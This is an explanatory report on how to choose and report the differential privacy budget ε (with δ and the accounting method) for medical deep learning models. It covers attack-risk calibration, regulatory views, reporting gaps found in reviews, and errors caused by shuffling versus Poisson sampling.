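A team that adopts a patient-level guarantee must still choose ε, and researchers have not agreed on how to do so. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues noted in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014) that earlier work had used values from 0.01 to 7, often without justification. In 2023, the draft guidelines by Near and Darais still listed the choice as an open question. When NIST announced the final version in March 2025, a co-author said there was "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness.

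### Following a convention

The quickest method is to adopt a threshold that specialists already use. Ponomareva and colleagues sort guarantees for trained models into three tiers and advise choosing the lowest feasible tier. They consider an ε of at most 1 strong, though large models often lose a lot of accuracy at that level. They call an ε of up to 10 "reasonable" for many applications. Above 10, they do not accept the guarantee alone as evidence that the data is anonymous, and they suggest extra measures such as testing the model with attacks before release.

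The tiers assume that the guarantee covers everything one person contributed and that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing that person. The chest X-ray model discussed earlier has ε = 7.89 per image, which looks like the middle tier. But for a patient with four images, its ε could be about 32, which is in the weakest tier.

The upper limit of 10 for epsilon comes from custom. Ponomareva and colleagues call it an undocumented but widely used goal, and support it with examples of deployed systems, published accuracy results and tests of attacks. Attackers who see only a model's predictions have so far done much worse than the theory allows. This finding is more relevant to a hospital that only lets outsiders query its model than to one that publishes the parameters.

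NIST's rule of thumb is stricter. The 2023 draft described ε ≤ 1 as giving strong protection in most cases and called the situation "less clear" for the larger values, up to about 20, that many deployments use. NIST's slides on the draft present "ε ≤ 1 is best" as the traditional rule. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* suggested values from 0.001 to 20. One said anything above 10 was "basically no privacy", while another accepted up to 20 for high-dimensional data. Medical images are high-dimensional, so these two experts could disagree about the same imaging model.

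A team that commits to a tier before training can't easily change the standard to suit a disappointing result. But tiers don't account for what membership in the training data reveals about a patient. The same tiers apply to the immunotherapy model, where membership reveals that a patient has cancer, and to a model trained on the general population.

### Following a precedent

A team can also point to a value that a respected organisation has used. In *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction*, Tertulino and Alencar (2026) simulated five hospitals training a model together, with ε ≈ 13.4 for one record at δ = 10⁻⁵. To support this value, they cited an ε of about 8 for Apple's keyboard and about 17.14 for the 2020 US census.

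The census value is hard to compare because it belongs to a different δ. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) gives the final production value as 18.19 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The Census Bureau did its accounting in a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which has a single parameter, ρ. Desfontaines, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, gives ρ = 2.63 for the redistricting tables. A standard conversion is

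ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

which gives 18.19 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and 13.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

That is very close to 13.4, but the census guarantee is for swapping one person's data for another's. In a table of counts, a swap can change two cells, while removing a person changes only one. With the same noise, a guarantee for adding or removing one person would have half the ρ and an ε of about 9. The census also released other tables with much larger budgets, including one detailed set with a ρ of 19.776, or an ε of about 50 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A team could therefore cite the same census as a precedent for a much more permissive choice.

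Apple's ε values are hard to compare with a medical model's for different reasons. Apple's phones add noise before the data leaves the device, so ε limits what Apple itself can learn from a phone's reports. The guarantee also covers only one day of a user's data. Desfontaines lists a daily ε of 16 for learning new words and 4 for emoji suggestions. Adding up 30 days at 16 gives 480, although he notes that Apple's other safeguards would presumably give a tighter guarantee against outsiders.

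The cardiovascular study is also a poor precedent for other medical teams. Its 30,000 patient records are synthetic, and fixed rules, such as a blood pressure threshold, determined which were high-risk. The choice of ε could not harm any patient, and the accuracy at ε = 13.4 is weak evidence of what real diagnoses would require. For a single release with Gaussian noise at ε = 13.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a membership inference attack could find up to 89% of members at a 10% false positive rate, although Tertulino and Alencar associate vulnerability to such attacks with ε above 20.

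There are few closer precedents. Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records of 2014 births at ε = 9.98, protecting each birth. In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues knew of only one launched model that was trained on private data and had a published guarantee. This was Google's Spanish keyboard model, which protected all the data from each device at ε = 8.9.

Published values can also be wrong. A project that shared household energy data reported ε = 0.843 after multiplying its original ε of 6.8 by the sampling rate. Desfontaines recalculated ε with the correct formula and got 4.72.

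Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, warn that engineers are coming to treat a few scattered values as de facto benchmarks. They propose that NIST host a moderated public registry, and a version with more than 30 entries is already online. They hope that easier comparison will push organisations towards stronger protection, but it could also weaken protection if teams cite the largest value they can find. A precedent is most useful as a rough check, after the team has converted its own guarantee and the precedent's to the same δ, unit and neighbouring relation.

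### Working from harm and compensation

Hsu and colleagues start from what a participant could lose. Let E be the expected cost to a patient, if she stays out of the study, of all the bad events that its results might cause. Taking part can raise this cost to at most e^ε · E, so the extra cost is at most (e^ε − 1)E. A rational patient would agree to take part if the hospital paid her at least that much. With N patients and a compensation fund of B, the hospital therefore needs

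N(e^ε − 1)E ≤ B, or ε ≤ ln(1 + B/(NE)).

The pancreatic cancer model was trained on scans from 975 patients. If an insurer using the published model would have a 0.1% chance of refusing a patient cover when her scan was left out of training, and a refusal would cost her $50,000, then E is $50. A fund of $100,000 would provide about $103 per patient and allow an ε of up to 1.1. If the chance of refusal were ten times smaller, the limit on ε would be 3.1.

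At ε = 8, the formula gives an upper bound of about $149,000 on the extra cost. The refusal itself would cost less than that, so the bound is no longer informative.

A nonzero δ can raise the extra cost by up to δ times the cost of the worst event. At the published δ of 0.001, that is up to $50 more per patient, which lowers the limit on ε from 1.1 to about 0.7. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the increase is at most five cents per patient.

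With this method, a team must name the harms it is worried about, and anyone who disagrees can change the inputs. The method can also show that a private study would cost less than an ordinary one. Hsu and colleagues found that this sometimes happens because, although a private study needs more participants, each faces less risk and needs less compensation.

However, the inputs are difficult to estimate. Few hospitals would know the chance of an insurance refusal to within a factor of ten, and the harm of revealing a diagnosis to an employer or a relative is hard to value in money. Using an average E also undercompensates the patients with the most to lose. Many medical datasets consist of old records whose subjects were never offered a choice or a payment. The team can still use the formula to estimate what compensation would have been fair, but these patients cannot correct a bad estimate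 by refusing to take part.

### Working from attack risk

A team can instead decide how much success it would tolerate from an attacker and solve for the noise. De Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, sets out this approach for readers without technical training, including data protection authorities. For a model trained with DP-SGD, it would work like this:

1. Choose a false positive rate α at which an attack would be worrying.
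2. Choose p, the largest tolerable share of members that an attack could find at that rate.
3. Calculate μ = Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which is the Gaussian trade-off curve solved for μ.
4. Use a numerical accountant to find the noise multiplier that keeps the whole training run within this μ.

The table applies the third step at a 1% false positive rate and converts the result to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Largest share of members found | μ | ε |
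|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 1.04 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 12 |
| 80% | 3.17 | 18 |

De Fondeville gives 80% as an example of a cap. Researchers commonly design studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, but an 80% cap would be very lax for a hospital, because an attacker could find four out of five patients while wrongly flagging only one outsider in a hundred.

He also proposes capping the relative disclosure risk, which is the largest factor by which a positive result can multiply an attacker's belief that someone is a member. Under pure differential privacy, this factor is at most e^ε. For Gaussian noise, it grows without limit as the false positive rate approaches zero, so the team has to pick a minimum false positive rate. At μ = 1.04, the factor is at most 10 with a minimum of 1%, but about 20 with a minimum of 0.1%.

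The amount of noise also depends on how a team calculates it from the tolerated risk. Suppose the team wants attackers to identify at most 10% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If it uses only the general bound for an (ε, δ) pair, it needs ε ≈ 2.3 and about 85% more noise than if it calculates the noise directly from the attack risk. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues argued for the direct calculation in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) and found that it made models more accurate at the same attack risk. In 2021, Bernau and colleagues proposed "identifiability scores", which express ε as a limit on how sure an attacker can become that a record was in the training data.

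Sometimes the main concern is that an adversary could learn a sensitive fact about a woman, such as whether she has cancer, rather than whether she is in the data. For this case, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, compare the odds the adversary would give that she has cancer if she was in the data with the odds if she was not. The organisation decides how much the release may increase the ratio between the two, and may set a different limit for each starting ratio. In their example, the ratio may increase tenfold if it starts very low, but may only double if it starts at 1, where participation by itself suggests nothing about the diagnosis.

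The strictest limit determines ε. Changing a patient's diagnosis in the data is the same as removing one record and adding another, so the release can multiply the ratio by at most e^(2ε) under pure differential privacy. A limit of 2 gives ε ≤ 0.35, and a limit of 10 gives ε ≤ 1.15. These values are much lower than those in most deep learning papers, partly because the limit has to hold even for the worst possible output.

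The calculation assumes that the adversary's beliefs about the other patients do not depend on the woman's own record. Pathiraja and Reiter warn that this assumption can fail in small datasets, or where records are related. A hospital with several members of one family in its data would have that problem.

### Working from clinical usefulness

De Fondeville contrasts these privacy-first strategies with a utility-first strategy, which begins with the accuracy users need. For a diagnostic model, the team would set the largest acceptable loss of clinical performance in advance, then look for the smallest ε that keeps the loss within that limit. The search itself also weakens the privacy guarantee, because every training run uses the patients' data.

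Suppose a team plans to train at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and stop as soon as a model is good enough. With Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, the μ values of the four runs combine to about 2.0, which gives ε ≈ 10. The team should report this total even if it stops at ε = 2, because the patients' data influenced the decision to stop.

Tuning can increase the total ε much more. If a team tries 20 combinations of learning rate and clipping limit at ε = 2 each and accounts for all the results, the total is ε ≈ 11.5. Ponomareva and colleagues cover methods that add less to ε, such as trying a random number of settings and releasing only the best model. A team can also tune on public or synthetic data without any privacy loss for its own patients. The cardiovascular study's synthetic records would be more useful for tuning than as a precedent for choosing ε.

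If the team trains a non-private model on the same patients and uses its accuracy to decide which private model passes, that decision also leaks information, because it depends on the patients' data without any added noise. The team can avoid this leak by using a fixed performance target from earlier published work. The training guarantee does not cover patients in the test set, so their privacy needs separate consideration.

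The main weakness of a utility-first strategy is that it may lead to an ε too large to protect anybody. In the experiments by Ziller and colleagues, the liver tumour model was useless at ε = 20 and performed as well as an ordinarily trained model at ε = 10⁹. A team that accepted the smallest ε with good enough performance would pick a value in between, however little privacy it gave. The team therefore also needs a ceiling on ε, which it can take from the harm or attack calculation. If no model meets the clinical target below that ceiling, the hospital should not release one with a differential privacy claim.

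If a model isn't accurate enough at the chosen ε, the team may have other options before giving up. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that more training data, larger batches and pre-training on public data can all improve accuracy at the same ε. For a rare disease, recruiting more hospitals may help more than raising ε from 8 to 10.

### How much does the exact value matter?

In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) argues that researchers give the exact value of ε too much weight, and that its order of magnitude, what the guarantee covers and whom patients have to trust matter more. She attributes the difficulty of choosing ε to privacy risk itself, which any rigorous method would struggle to measure. She fears that the phrase "no one knows how to set ε" drives organisations towards methods that seem easier to explain but do not protect people.

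A team can lower ε on paper without adding any protection. In federated training with n participants, the same noise gives an ε about √n times smaller if the accounting assumes a trusted server. A team can also count only the diagnosis as private and leave the patient's other data out of the guarantee, but treating that data as public makes little sense if it predicts the diagnosis well.

Cyffers also argues that a fairly large ε can still be meaningful when there are many possible answers. For example, a phone might report a user's favourite emoji from a set of 3,790, sometimes replacing it with a random one. If there were only two emoji, ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) would mean that the phone reports the right one 75% of the time. With 3,790, the same ε means that it reports the right one only 0.08% of the time, and reaching 75% requires an ε of about 9.3.

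This example works only if the observer has no idea which emoji to expect. If the observer has already narrowed the choice to two, then at ε = 9.3 the odds of one over the other can change by a factor of about 11,000. Medical attackers may well be in that position. For example, a relative may already suspect a particular diagnosis and only need to confirm it.

Other researchers want more than an order of magnitude. De Fondeville thinks comparing the world with and without a patient's data conveys the idea of differential privacy but does not make ε concrete enough for people who have to choose it. Pathiraja and Reiter developed their method because practitioners struggle to interpret ε. Gomez and colleagues would report μ instead. Cyffers accepts such measures for internal accounting but prefers to convert the result to (ε, δ) so that everyone uses the same format. She does not think a slightly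 loose conversion matters.

The attack limits support part of her case. For Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵ and a 10% false positive rate, an attack can find at most 65% of members at ε = 8 and about 71% at ε = 9. That difference matters less than whether the guarantee covers images or patients. But orders of magnitude are too coarse for the range most medical teams consider. ε = 2 and ε = 8 both fall between 1 and 10, but their limits are 22% and 65%.

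### Who should decide?

De Fondeville calls the acceptable level of risk a socio-political decision, which depends on the data, the expected benefits and who will receive the results. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the law might determine which harms a study is responsible for. A model's developers can calculate the consequences of each ε, but they have an interest in high accuracy, while the patients bear the privacy risk. It would be better for developers to present a few options to a committee that includes patients and can reject every option. Since attacks work much better on some patients than others, the committee should hear from the groups most at risk.

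Patients can take part in choosing ε if someone explains the choice well. *What Are the Chances?*, a 2023 paper on explaining ε, surveyed 963 people about a hypothetical request for their data. Explanations that gave the odds of a harmful inference with and without the person's data worked better than examples of noisy outputs, and better than a standard description that left out ε. People who were given information about ε were more willing to share their data than those given the standard description. Their willingness fell as the protection weakened, so they were evidently responding to the level of risk, although a survey can't show what they would do in a hospital.

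A hospital could describe its own model in the same way. At ε = 1 with Gaussian noise, it could tell patients, "If an attacker wrongly flags 10 out of every 100 people whose scans we did not use, they can correctly flag at most 16 out of every 100 whose scans we did use."

### When do regulators consider a model anonymous?

European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous data, so a hospital needs to know whether its model counts as anonymous. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. The board mentioned differential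 privacy as a relevant safeguard but did not set a value of ε.

This legal test covers only the means that people are reasonably likely to use, while the guarantee given by ε holds against every possible attacker. A small ε for each patient is therefore strong evidence that a model is anonymous. A model with a large ε may still be anonymous, but the hospital would need other evidence, such as the results of realistic attacks. A guarantee for each image rather than each patient is weaker evidence, because the law protects people.

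De Fondeville notes that the EU's data protection regulation and its Swiss counterpart govern the data an organisation has collected, not general facts that others might use to draw conclusions about someone. An authority reviewing a hospital's model would therefore look at the added risk to the patients whose scans it used, which is the risk that ε limits. He considers absolute anonymisation unrealistic and wants authorities to judge how much risk is acceptable, not only whether data is anonymous.

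## Why do medical papers leave out delta and the accountant?

Patients, ethics committees and data protection authorities can judge a team's choice of ε only if the team also reports δ and says how it calculated the total privacy loss. Many medical papers leave these details out. The best evidence of how many do so is a review of 74 studies by Mohammadi and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026.

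### What the review found

Mohammadi and colleagues searched four databases for studies published up to 1 March 2025 that applied differential privacy to deep learning in healthcare. The search returned 4,242 records, or 2,600 without duplicates. They read 71 articles in full and kept 51, then added 23 from reference lists and preprints.

They write that most studies report ε but that δ is "often missing or inconsistently stated", a judgement they don't support with a count. Many of the studies that do state δ use a value between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while others pick a value without giving a reason. None of the review's six tables has a column for δ. The table that compares performance with and without privacy gives only ε, even for studies that reported both. It lists the pancreatic cancer model with ε = 8.0 but omits its δ of 0.001.

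Two of the review's tables list the type of noise and the accounting method for each study, with "NA" where the information was not available, so readers can count the missing accounting methods.

| Type of study | Rows | Rows with no accounting method |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, data in one place | 20 | 3 |
| DP-SGD, federated | 9 | 5 |
| Other methods | 33 | 18 |
| Total | 62 | 26 |

Among the DP-SGD studies, the federated ones lack an accounting method far more often, which agrees with the reviewers' remark that federated studies often omit key parameters. With only nine federated studies, chance could explain part of the difference. Five of the eight DP-SGD studies with no accounting method have an ε in the performance table, with values from 0.3 to 10. The other three, all federated, have no ε there.

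When the reviewers found an accounting method, it was rarely a recent one. Of the 36 rows with a method, 16 list Rényi DP, 10 linear composition, 8 the moments accountant and 2 Gaussian differential privacy. None lists a PRV or PLD accountant, the most precise kind, so most of these studies probably reported a larger ε than such an accountant would have given for the same training.

### How reliable is the count?

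An "NA" can be correct, because some procedures don't need an accountant. Laplace noise is the main example. If one record can change a published number by at most Δ, adding Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε limits the privacy loss to ε for every possible output. A single release then satisfies pure DP, with δ = 0 and no other privacy losses to add. The same is true of a single use of randomised response, or of the exponential mechanism, which chooses an answer from a list and favours the more useful ones.

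These are the only mechanisms listed in 11 of the 18 "NA" rows for other methods. But some of those studies may still have needed an accountant. One trained a federated model to detect stress, and federated training normally takes many rounds, so the privacy losses add up even with Laplace noise. Of the other seven rows, five involve Gaussian noise, which always needs a δ, and two do not identify the mechanism.

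An "NA" may also mean that the reviewers misread a paper, and the review contains several signs of careless extraction. According to its text, the stress-detection study did not report ε, δ or the accountant, but its performance table gives a result for that study at ε = 1. One row carries the name of one research group and the reference number of another. A figure caption gives the number of DP-SGD studies as 67, while the table of those studies has 29 rows. The two accounting tables together have 62 rows for 74 studies, so the counts are good evidence that omission is common but cannot be turned into a percentage of the whole literature.

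### What can't a reader work out?

Without δ, a reader cannot tell how much privacy a given ε provides. For a single release with Gaussian noise at ε = 8, an attack with a 10% false positive rate could identify at most 79% of members if δ was 10⁻³, and at most 49% if δ was 10⁻⁹.

If a paper doesn't name its accounting method, a reader cannot tell how much of ε comes from a loose calculation. In the experiments by Abadi and colleagues, the choice of method alone changed ε more than sevenfold.

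Papers sometimes don't make clear whether ε covers all of training or only one round. Suppose several hospitals train a model for 100 rounds, use all their patients' data in every round, and report "ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵" with Gaussian noise. If ε = 1 covers all 100 rounds, an attack can find at most 16% of members at a 10% false positive rate. If it covers only one round, the total ε is about 14 and the limit is 92%.

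A reader can work out some missing details from those a paper reports, as the next table shows. "Settings" here means the noise multiplier, sampling rate, number of steps and sampling scheme.

| Missing detail | What the reader cannot tell | Can other details replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| δ | how strong the stated ε is | yes, if the paper gives the settings |
| Accounting method | whether ε is precise, loose or invalid | yes, if the paper gives δ and the settings |
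| Settings | whether ε is correct, and what it would be at another δ | only in part |
| Number of records | whether δ is small enough | often, from the batch size and sampling rate |
| Unit of privacy | whether the guarantee covers an image, a patient or a hospital | only from the code or a detailed description |
| Neighbouring relation | whether the guarantee covers adding or removing a record, or swapping one | only from the code or a detailed description |

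The training settings are therefore the most useful details to publish, but Mohammadi and colleagues found that papers often omit the noise multiplier and the number of training epochs too.

### Possible causes

Mohammadi and colleagues did not ask researchers why they left details out, so every explanation is partly an inference, though some have more evidence than others.

**Researchers may focus on ε and overlook the other details.** This explanation has the most direct support, though the support comes from privacy experts, not medical researchers. *We Need a Standard*, the study on designing a privacy label, reports interviews with 12 experts in 2024. One said that "everything besides epsilon is overlooked", and another that discussions of differential privacy had become discussions of ε alone. In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues wrote that papers across machine learning often report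 only ε and possibly δ. The medical review's own performance table does the same.

**δ as a constant.** Researchers may see no point in reporting a number they believe everyone sets the same way. Setting δ by convention is well documented. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used δ = 10⁻⁶ for four datasets, one of them from a hospital, because the literature recommends a value far below one over the number of records. That paper did report its δ. One of the interviewed experts suggested that a privacy label for the public might not need δ, because there is "more consensus" about it than about ε.

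The other interviews do not support that consensus. One expert gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ as common practice, another suggested 1/√n, and a third preferred 1/(n log n), where n is the size of the dataset. For the 153,502 chest X-rays discussed earlier, the last two rules give about 0.0026 and 0.0000005, which differ by a factor of almost 5,000. The 1/√n rule would allow about 390 expected exposures in the worst case. A reader who assumes the "consensus" value for a missing δ could therefore be badly wrong.

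Mohammadi and colleagues may unintentionally encourage researchers to leave out δ. They describe it as the probability that the guarantee may not hold, and say that setting it near 1/n keeps it negligible. This makes δ sound like a technicality, but at δ = 1/n the definition allows one record to be exposed on average.

Software defaults may explain some of these omissions. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, most major DP-SGD libraries have a routine that calculates ε after training. Most of these routines assume that the guarantee covers single examples, that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one example, and that batches come from Poisson sampling. The user enters a few numbers and gets ε back, so someone who has never had to choose an accountant or a unit of privacy may not realise there is anything to report.

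The software's defaults are documented, but their effect on medical papers is an inference. The defaults explain a missing accountant better than a missing δ, because a team cannot calculate ε for DP-SGD without a δ. If the software did not supply one, the team must have chosen it and then left it out of the paper.

A rough test using the medical review's reference list doesn't support page limits as the main cause of these omissions. If they were, conference papers, which are usually short, should omit the accounting method more often than journal articles. Of the 29 DP-SGD studies, 12 appeared at conferences or workshops and 15 in journals, and 4 in each group omit the method, so the difference in rates is too small to support this explanation. The remaining two are preprints, and both give the method. The missing details would also fit in less than a line, as in "ε = 7.89 per image at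 δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶ (Rényi accountant)".

Federated studies often omit delta and the accountant, possibly because they have more to explain, such as who adds the noise, whether the hospitals trust the server and how many rounds each hospital joins. Some researchers may also feel that keeping the data at each hospital already provides privacy, and that the noise is an extra. Mohammadi and colleagues write that federated learning offers "inherent privacy", although sharing updates instead of records does not protect patients from attacks on the finished model. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

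### Medical checklists

Medical researchers often follow a reporting checklist when they write papers. For models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, the main one is TRIPOD+AI. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists its 27 items, divided into 52 subitems. None mentions differential privacy, ε, δ or any other measure of what a model reveals about its training data.

A team can complete every item on the checklist for a model trained with DP-SGD without saying that it added any noise. A careful team could still report delta and the accountant under the subitem on model-building steps, which includes the tuning of settings, or the one on the availability of analysis code. Collins and colleagues describe the checklist as a minimum and allow authors to use a supplement when a journal limits article length.

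Other checklists deal with privacy at a different stage. CLAIM, for AI studies in medical imaging, has an item on how researchers de-identified the data and removed protected health information. De-identification removes names and other identifying details before training, but it does not limit what the trained model reveals about the records, so researchers can answer this item fully without reporting ε or δ. CONSORT-AI covers reports of clinical trials that test an AI tool on patients. The tool has usually finished training by then, so a trial report is unlikely to include its privacy settings.

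*AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care* (Akhmad, Slob and colleagues, 2026) combines 25 reporting standards, including these three, into one list of 134 questions. Its summary of the ethical topics mentions fairness, explainability, interpretability and related risks, but not privacy. This suggests that differential privacy has not been a priority, although some of the standards may still include a question about it.

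Adding δ to a reporting checklist may not be enough to get it reported. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Deep Learning Models on Knee MRIs* used CLAIM to assess 12 studies of torn knee cartilage and reported that none had followed the item on de-identification. That result is doubtful because the same passage says the studies addressed the first 13 items "very well", and de-identification is item 12. *Current Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence in MM Imaging*, a review of AI imaging for multiple myeloma, scored eight studies and found de-identification among the most overlooked items in its section of the checklist. If researchers skip a familiar privacy item, they may also skip a new one about δ.

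### Does using a model spend its privacy budget?

A paper also needs to say where the noise enters, because this determines what a hospital has to do after release. Mohammadi and colleagues contradict themselves about this. They write in their background section that queries to a finished DP-trained model are post-processing and cause no further privacy loss, but in their discussion they write that each query uses some of the privacy budget and that a malicious user could partly cancel the noise by repeating questions. They advise hospitals to limit queries per user and to refuse queries once the budget is exhausted.

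The background section is right about models trained with DP-SGD, because repeating a question to such a model gives the same answer, with no fresh noise to average out. The warning in the discussion applies to systems that query the original records or add new noise for each answer, and to models that a hospital keeps training on the same patients.

A hospital that followed the discussion could switch off a useful diagnostic model for no privacy benefit. A hospital that made the opposite mistake, allowing unlimited queries to a system that adds noise to each answer, could reveal information about its patients. If a paper reports only ε and δ, the hospital can't determine from them which kind of system it has.

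### Three proposals for better reporting

Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that researchers report performance with and without privacy, and at several values of ε. They also recommend stating ε, δ and the accounting method, and describing the model, the dataset size, any pre-training and the other training settings.

Ponomareva and colleagues focus on the guarantee itself. They ask for:

- the setting, for example whether patients have to trust whoever trains the model
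- which uses of the data the guarantee covers, and in particular whether it includes tuning
- what the private procedure releases
- the unit of privacy and the neighbouring relation
- the accounting method, its assumptions and whether the training met them
- the formal guarantee for the final model and for tuning
- open-source code, where possible.

The team would answer the question about queries in the item on what the procedure releases. For DP-SGD, they would explain that the guarantee covers the whole sequence of noisy gradients, and therefore the finished model and anything computed from it.

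The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* considered all kinds of public releases, not only trained models. Their answers fall into nine categories: privacy parameters, the unit of privacy, usefulness of the results, the mechanism, algorithm settings, the deployment model (such as who processes the data), measured attack success, plain interpretations of the guarantee, and a mixed group that includes the software and the purpose of the release.

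| Detail | Mohammadi and colleagues | Ponomareva and colleagues | Expert interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and δ | yes | yes | yes |
| Accounting method | yes | yes | no |
| Whether its assumptions hold | no | yes | no |
| Unit of privacy | no | yes | yes |
| Neighbouring relation | no | yes | yes |
| Whether tuning is covered | no | yes | no |
| Training settings | yes | through the code | yes |
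| Performance | yes | no | yes |
| Performance at several values of ε | yes | no | no |
| Results of attacks | no | no | yes |
| Interpretation of the risk | no | no | yes |

ε and δ are the only details in this table that all three lists explicitly include. The most serious gap is the unit of privacy, which is absent from the medical recommendations. A paper could follow all four and still leave readers unsure whether ε = 8 applies to one X-ray or to everything a patient contributed. Seven of the 12 experts named the unit as a detail that people often overlook.

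The experts' omission of the accounting method is less serious, since their list includes the noise multiplier and other training settings. Mohammadi and colleagues also single out the clipping limit in their advice to regulators. Reporting this limit helps others repeat the training, but ε does not depend on it, so the noise multiplier would be more useful for checking the guarantee.

Two of the medical recommendations weaken patients' privacy in ways that the review does not mention. To report performance without privacy, a team has to train a model on the patients' data with no noise, and the published ε does not cover that result. A single rounded accuracy figure probably reveals very little about any patient, but the paper should say that the guarantee excludes it. Reporting performance at several values of ε means training several private models, which raises the total ε just as a search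 for the best ε does. Both disclosures belong under Ponomareva and colleagues' item on which uses of the data the guarantee covers.

The experts asked for attack results, which would give readers something concrete, but one expert worried that such results could become "privacy theater" because they often describe average cases. That worry is reasonable for medical data, where attacks that do little better than guessing on average can be nearly perfect for a few patients. A paper that reports attack results should therefore include results for the worst-affected patients. To help readers interpret the risk, the experts suggested error rates like those of a statistical test, which a team could derive from μ.

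### Can anyone enforce these proposals?

None of the three lists is binding. Ponomareva and colleagues offer theirs as advice to practitioners. The interview team built a prototype label with a simple first layer and a technical second one, but describes it as an unevaluated, exploratory illustration, not a proposed standard. Mohammadi and colleagues want regulators to require ε, δ, the accounting method, the clipping limit and performance at several privacy levels, but cite none that does.

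Journals have more immediate power. Akhmad and colleagues note that reporting guidelines are becoming mandatory for publication, so an item in TRIPOD+AI or CLAIM would reach most of the researchers concerned. But revising a checklist is slow. Collins and colleagues announced TRIPOD+AI in April 2019 and published it in April 2024, after two rounds of surveys in which an item generally needed support from at least 70% of participants. Most medical prediction models do not use differential privacy, so an item about δ might not reach that threshold.

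A short supplement to an existing checklist may be more realistic. TRIPOD already has one for studies whose data come in clusters, such as patients from several hospitals. A similar supplement for differentially private models could include the unit of privacy and the training settings as well as ε and δ. Until one exists, editors and peer reviewers can ask for these details.

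## When is a fully reported epsilon still wrong?

A paper can report every detail on those three lists and still give the wrong ε. A privacy accountant calculates ε from the settings that a team enters, without access to the training code. If the code samples records, clips gradients or adds noise differently from those settings, the calculated ε is correct for the settings but not for the model that was trained.

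### Shuffling instead of sampling

The most common mismatch between the privacy accounting and the training software is in how batches are formed. The standard accounting for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, which draws each record independently for every batch. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and splits it into batches of equal size, so each record appears exactly once per epoch.

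Engineers shuffle because Poisson batches vary in size, which makes some software recompile its calculations, and Google's TPU chips accept only inputs of a fixed shape. Picking records at random is also slow when a dataset is too large for the computer's memory. The mismatch goes back to Abadi and colleagues (2016), who wrote that batches came from shuffling in practice but assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis". Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) report in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that most DP-SGD software still shuffles, though Opacus is a rare exception that offers Poisson sampling. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues describe drawing each image for the chest X-ray model with a fixed probability, which matches the accountant's assumption.

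Shuffling can weaken privacy because batches of equal size may reveal which one holds a patient's record. Suppose each batch holds 128 scans, the clipping limit is 1, and an attacker knows that one woman's scan raises the sum of gradients by 1 while every other patient's scan lowers it by 1. Because the batch size is fixed, the neighbouring dataset replaces her scan with a blank record, which contributes 0, instead of removing it. Before noise is added, the batch with her place in it sums to −126 if her scan is there and −127 if the blank is, while every other batch sums to −128. If the noise is small, the attacker can find her batch in either case and concentrate on it, so shuffling hasn't hidden her position. With Poisson sampling, the number of other scans in a batch doesn't depend on whether hers is there, so the other scans give no clue to her position.

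Chua and colleagues used such a case to calculate a minimum ε for shuffling. The table covers one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Noise multiplier | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling | ε with a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 | about 11.00 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 | about 3.6 |

With a fixed order, the attacker knows which batch holds her scan, so ε is the same as for a single release with Gaussian noise. Shuffling can't give a larger ε than that, so the last column is also an upper limit for shuffling. At σ = 0.5, a team that shuffled its data but reported the Poisson value would claim ε = 1.96 when the true value is about 11. An observer's odds could then rise by a factor of about 60,000, not 7. At σ = 1.3, the true value could be anywhere from 0.26 to 3.6.

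For large enough values of ε, shuffling is more private than Poisson sampling, in that it has the smaller δ. This is because Poisson sampling can draw the same record several times in an epoch, which shuffling cannot.

Most training lasts for many epochs. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the lower bounds to multiple epochs and again found substantial gaps, both when every epoch reuses one shuffled order and when the data is reshuffled each epoch. A team that has already shuffled its data could report the fixed-order ε, which is always valid but grows quickly with the number of epochs. Over E epochs, it equals the ε of a single release with noise σ/√E. With σ = 1, 150 epochs and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 126.

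Actually using Poisson sampling is a better solution, and the same team made it practical for very large datasets by setting a maximum batch size. The software fills smaller batches with zero-weight examples, drops the excess from larger ones, and makes a small correction to the privacy accounting. With an average batch size of 128 and a maximum of 256, fewer than one batch in 10²⁰ would be too large. At the same noise level, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on shuffled data.

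### Testing a guarantee by attacking it

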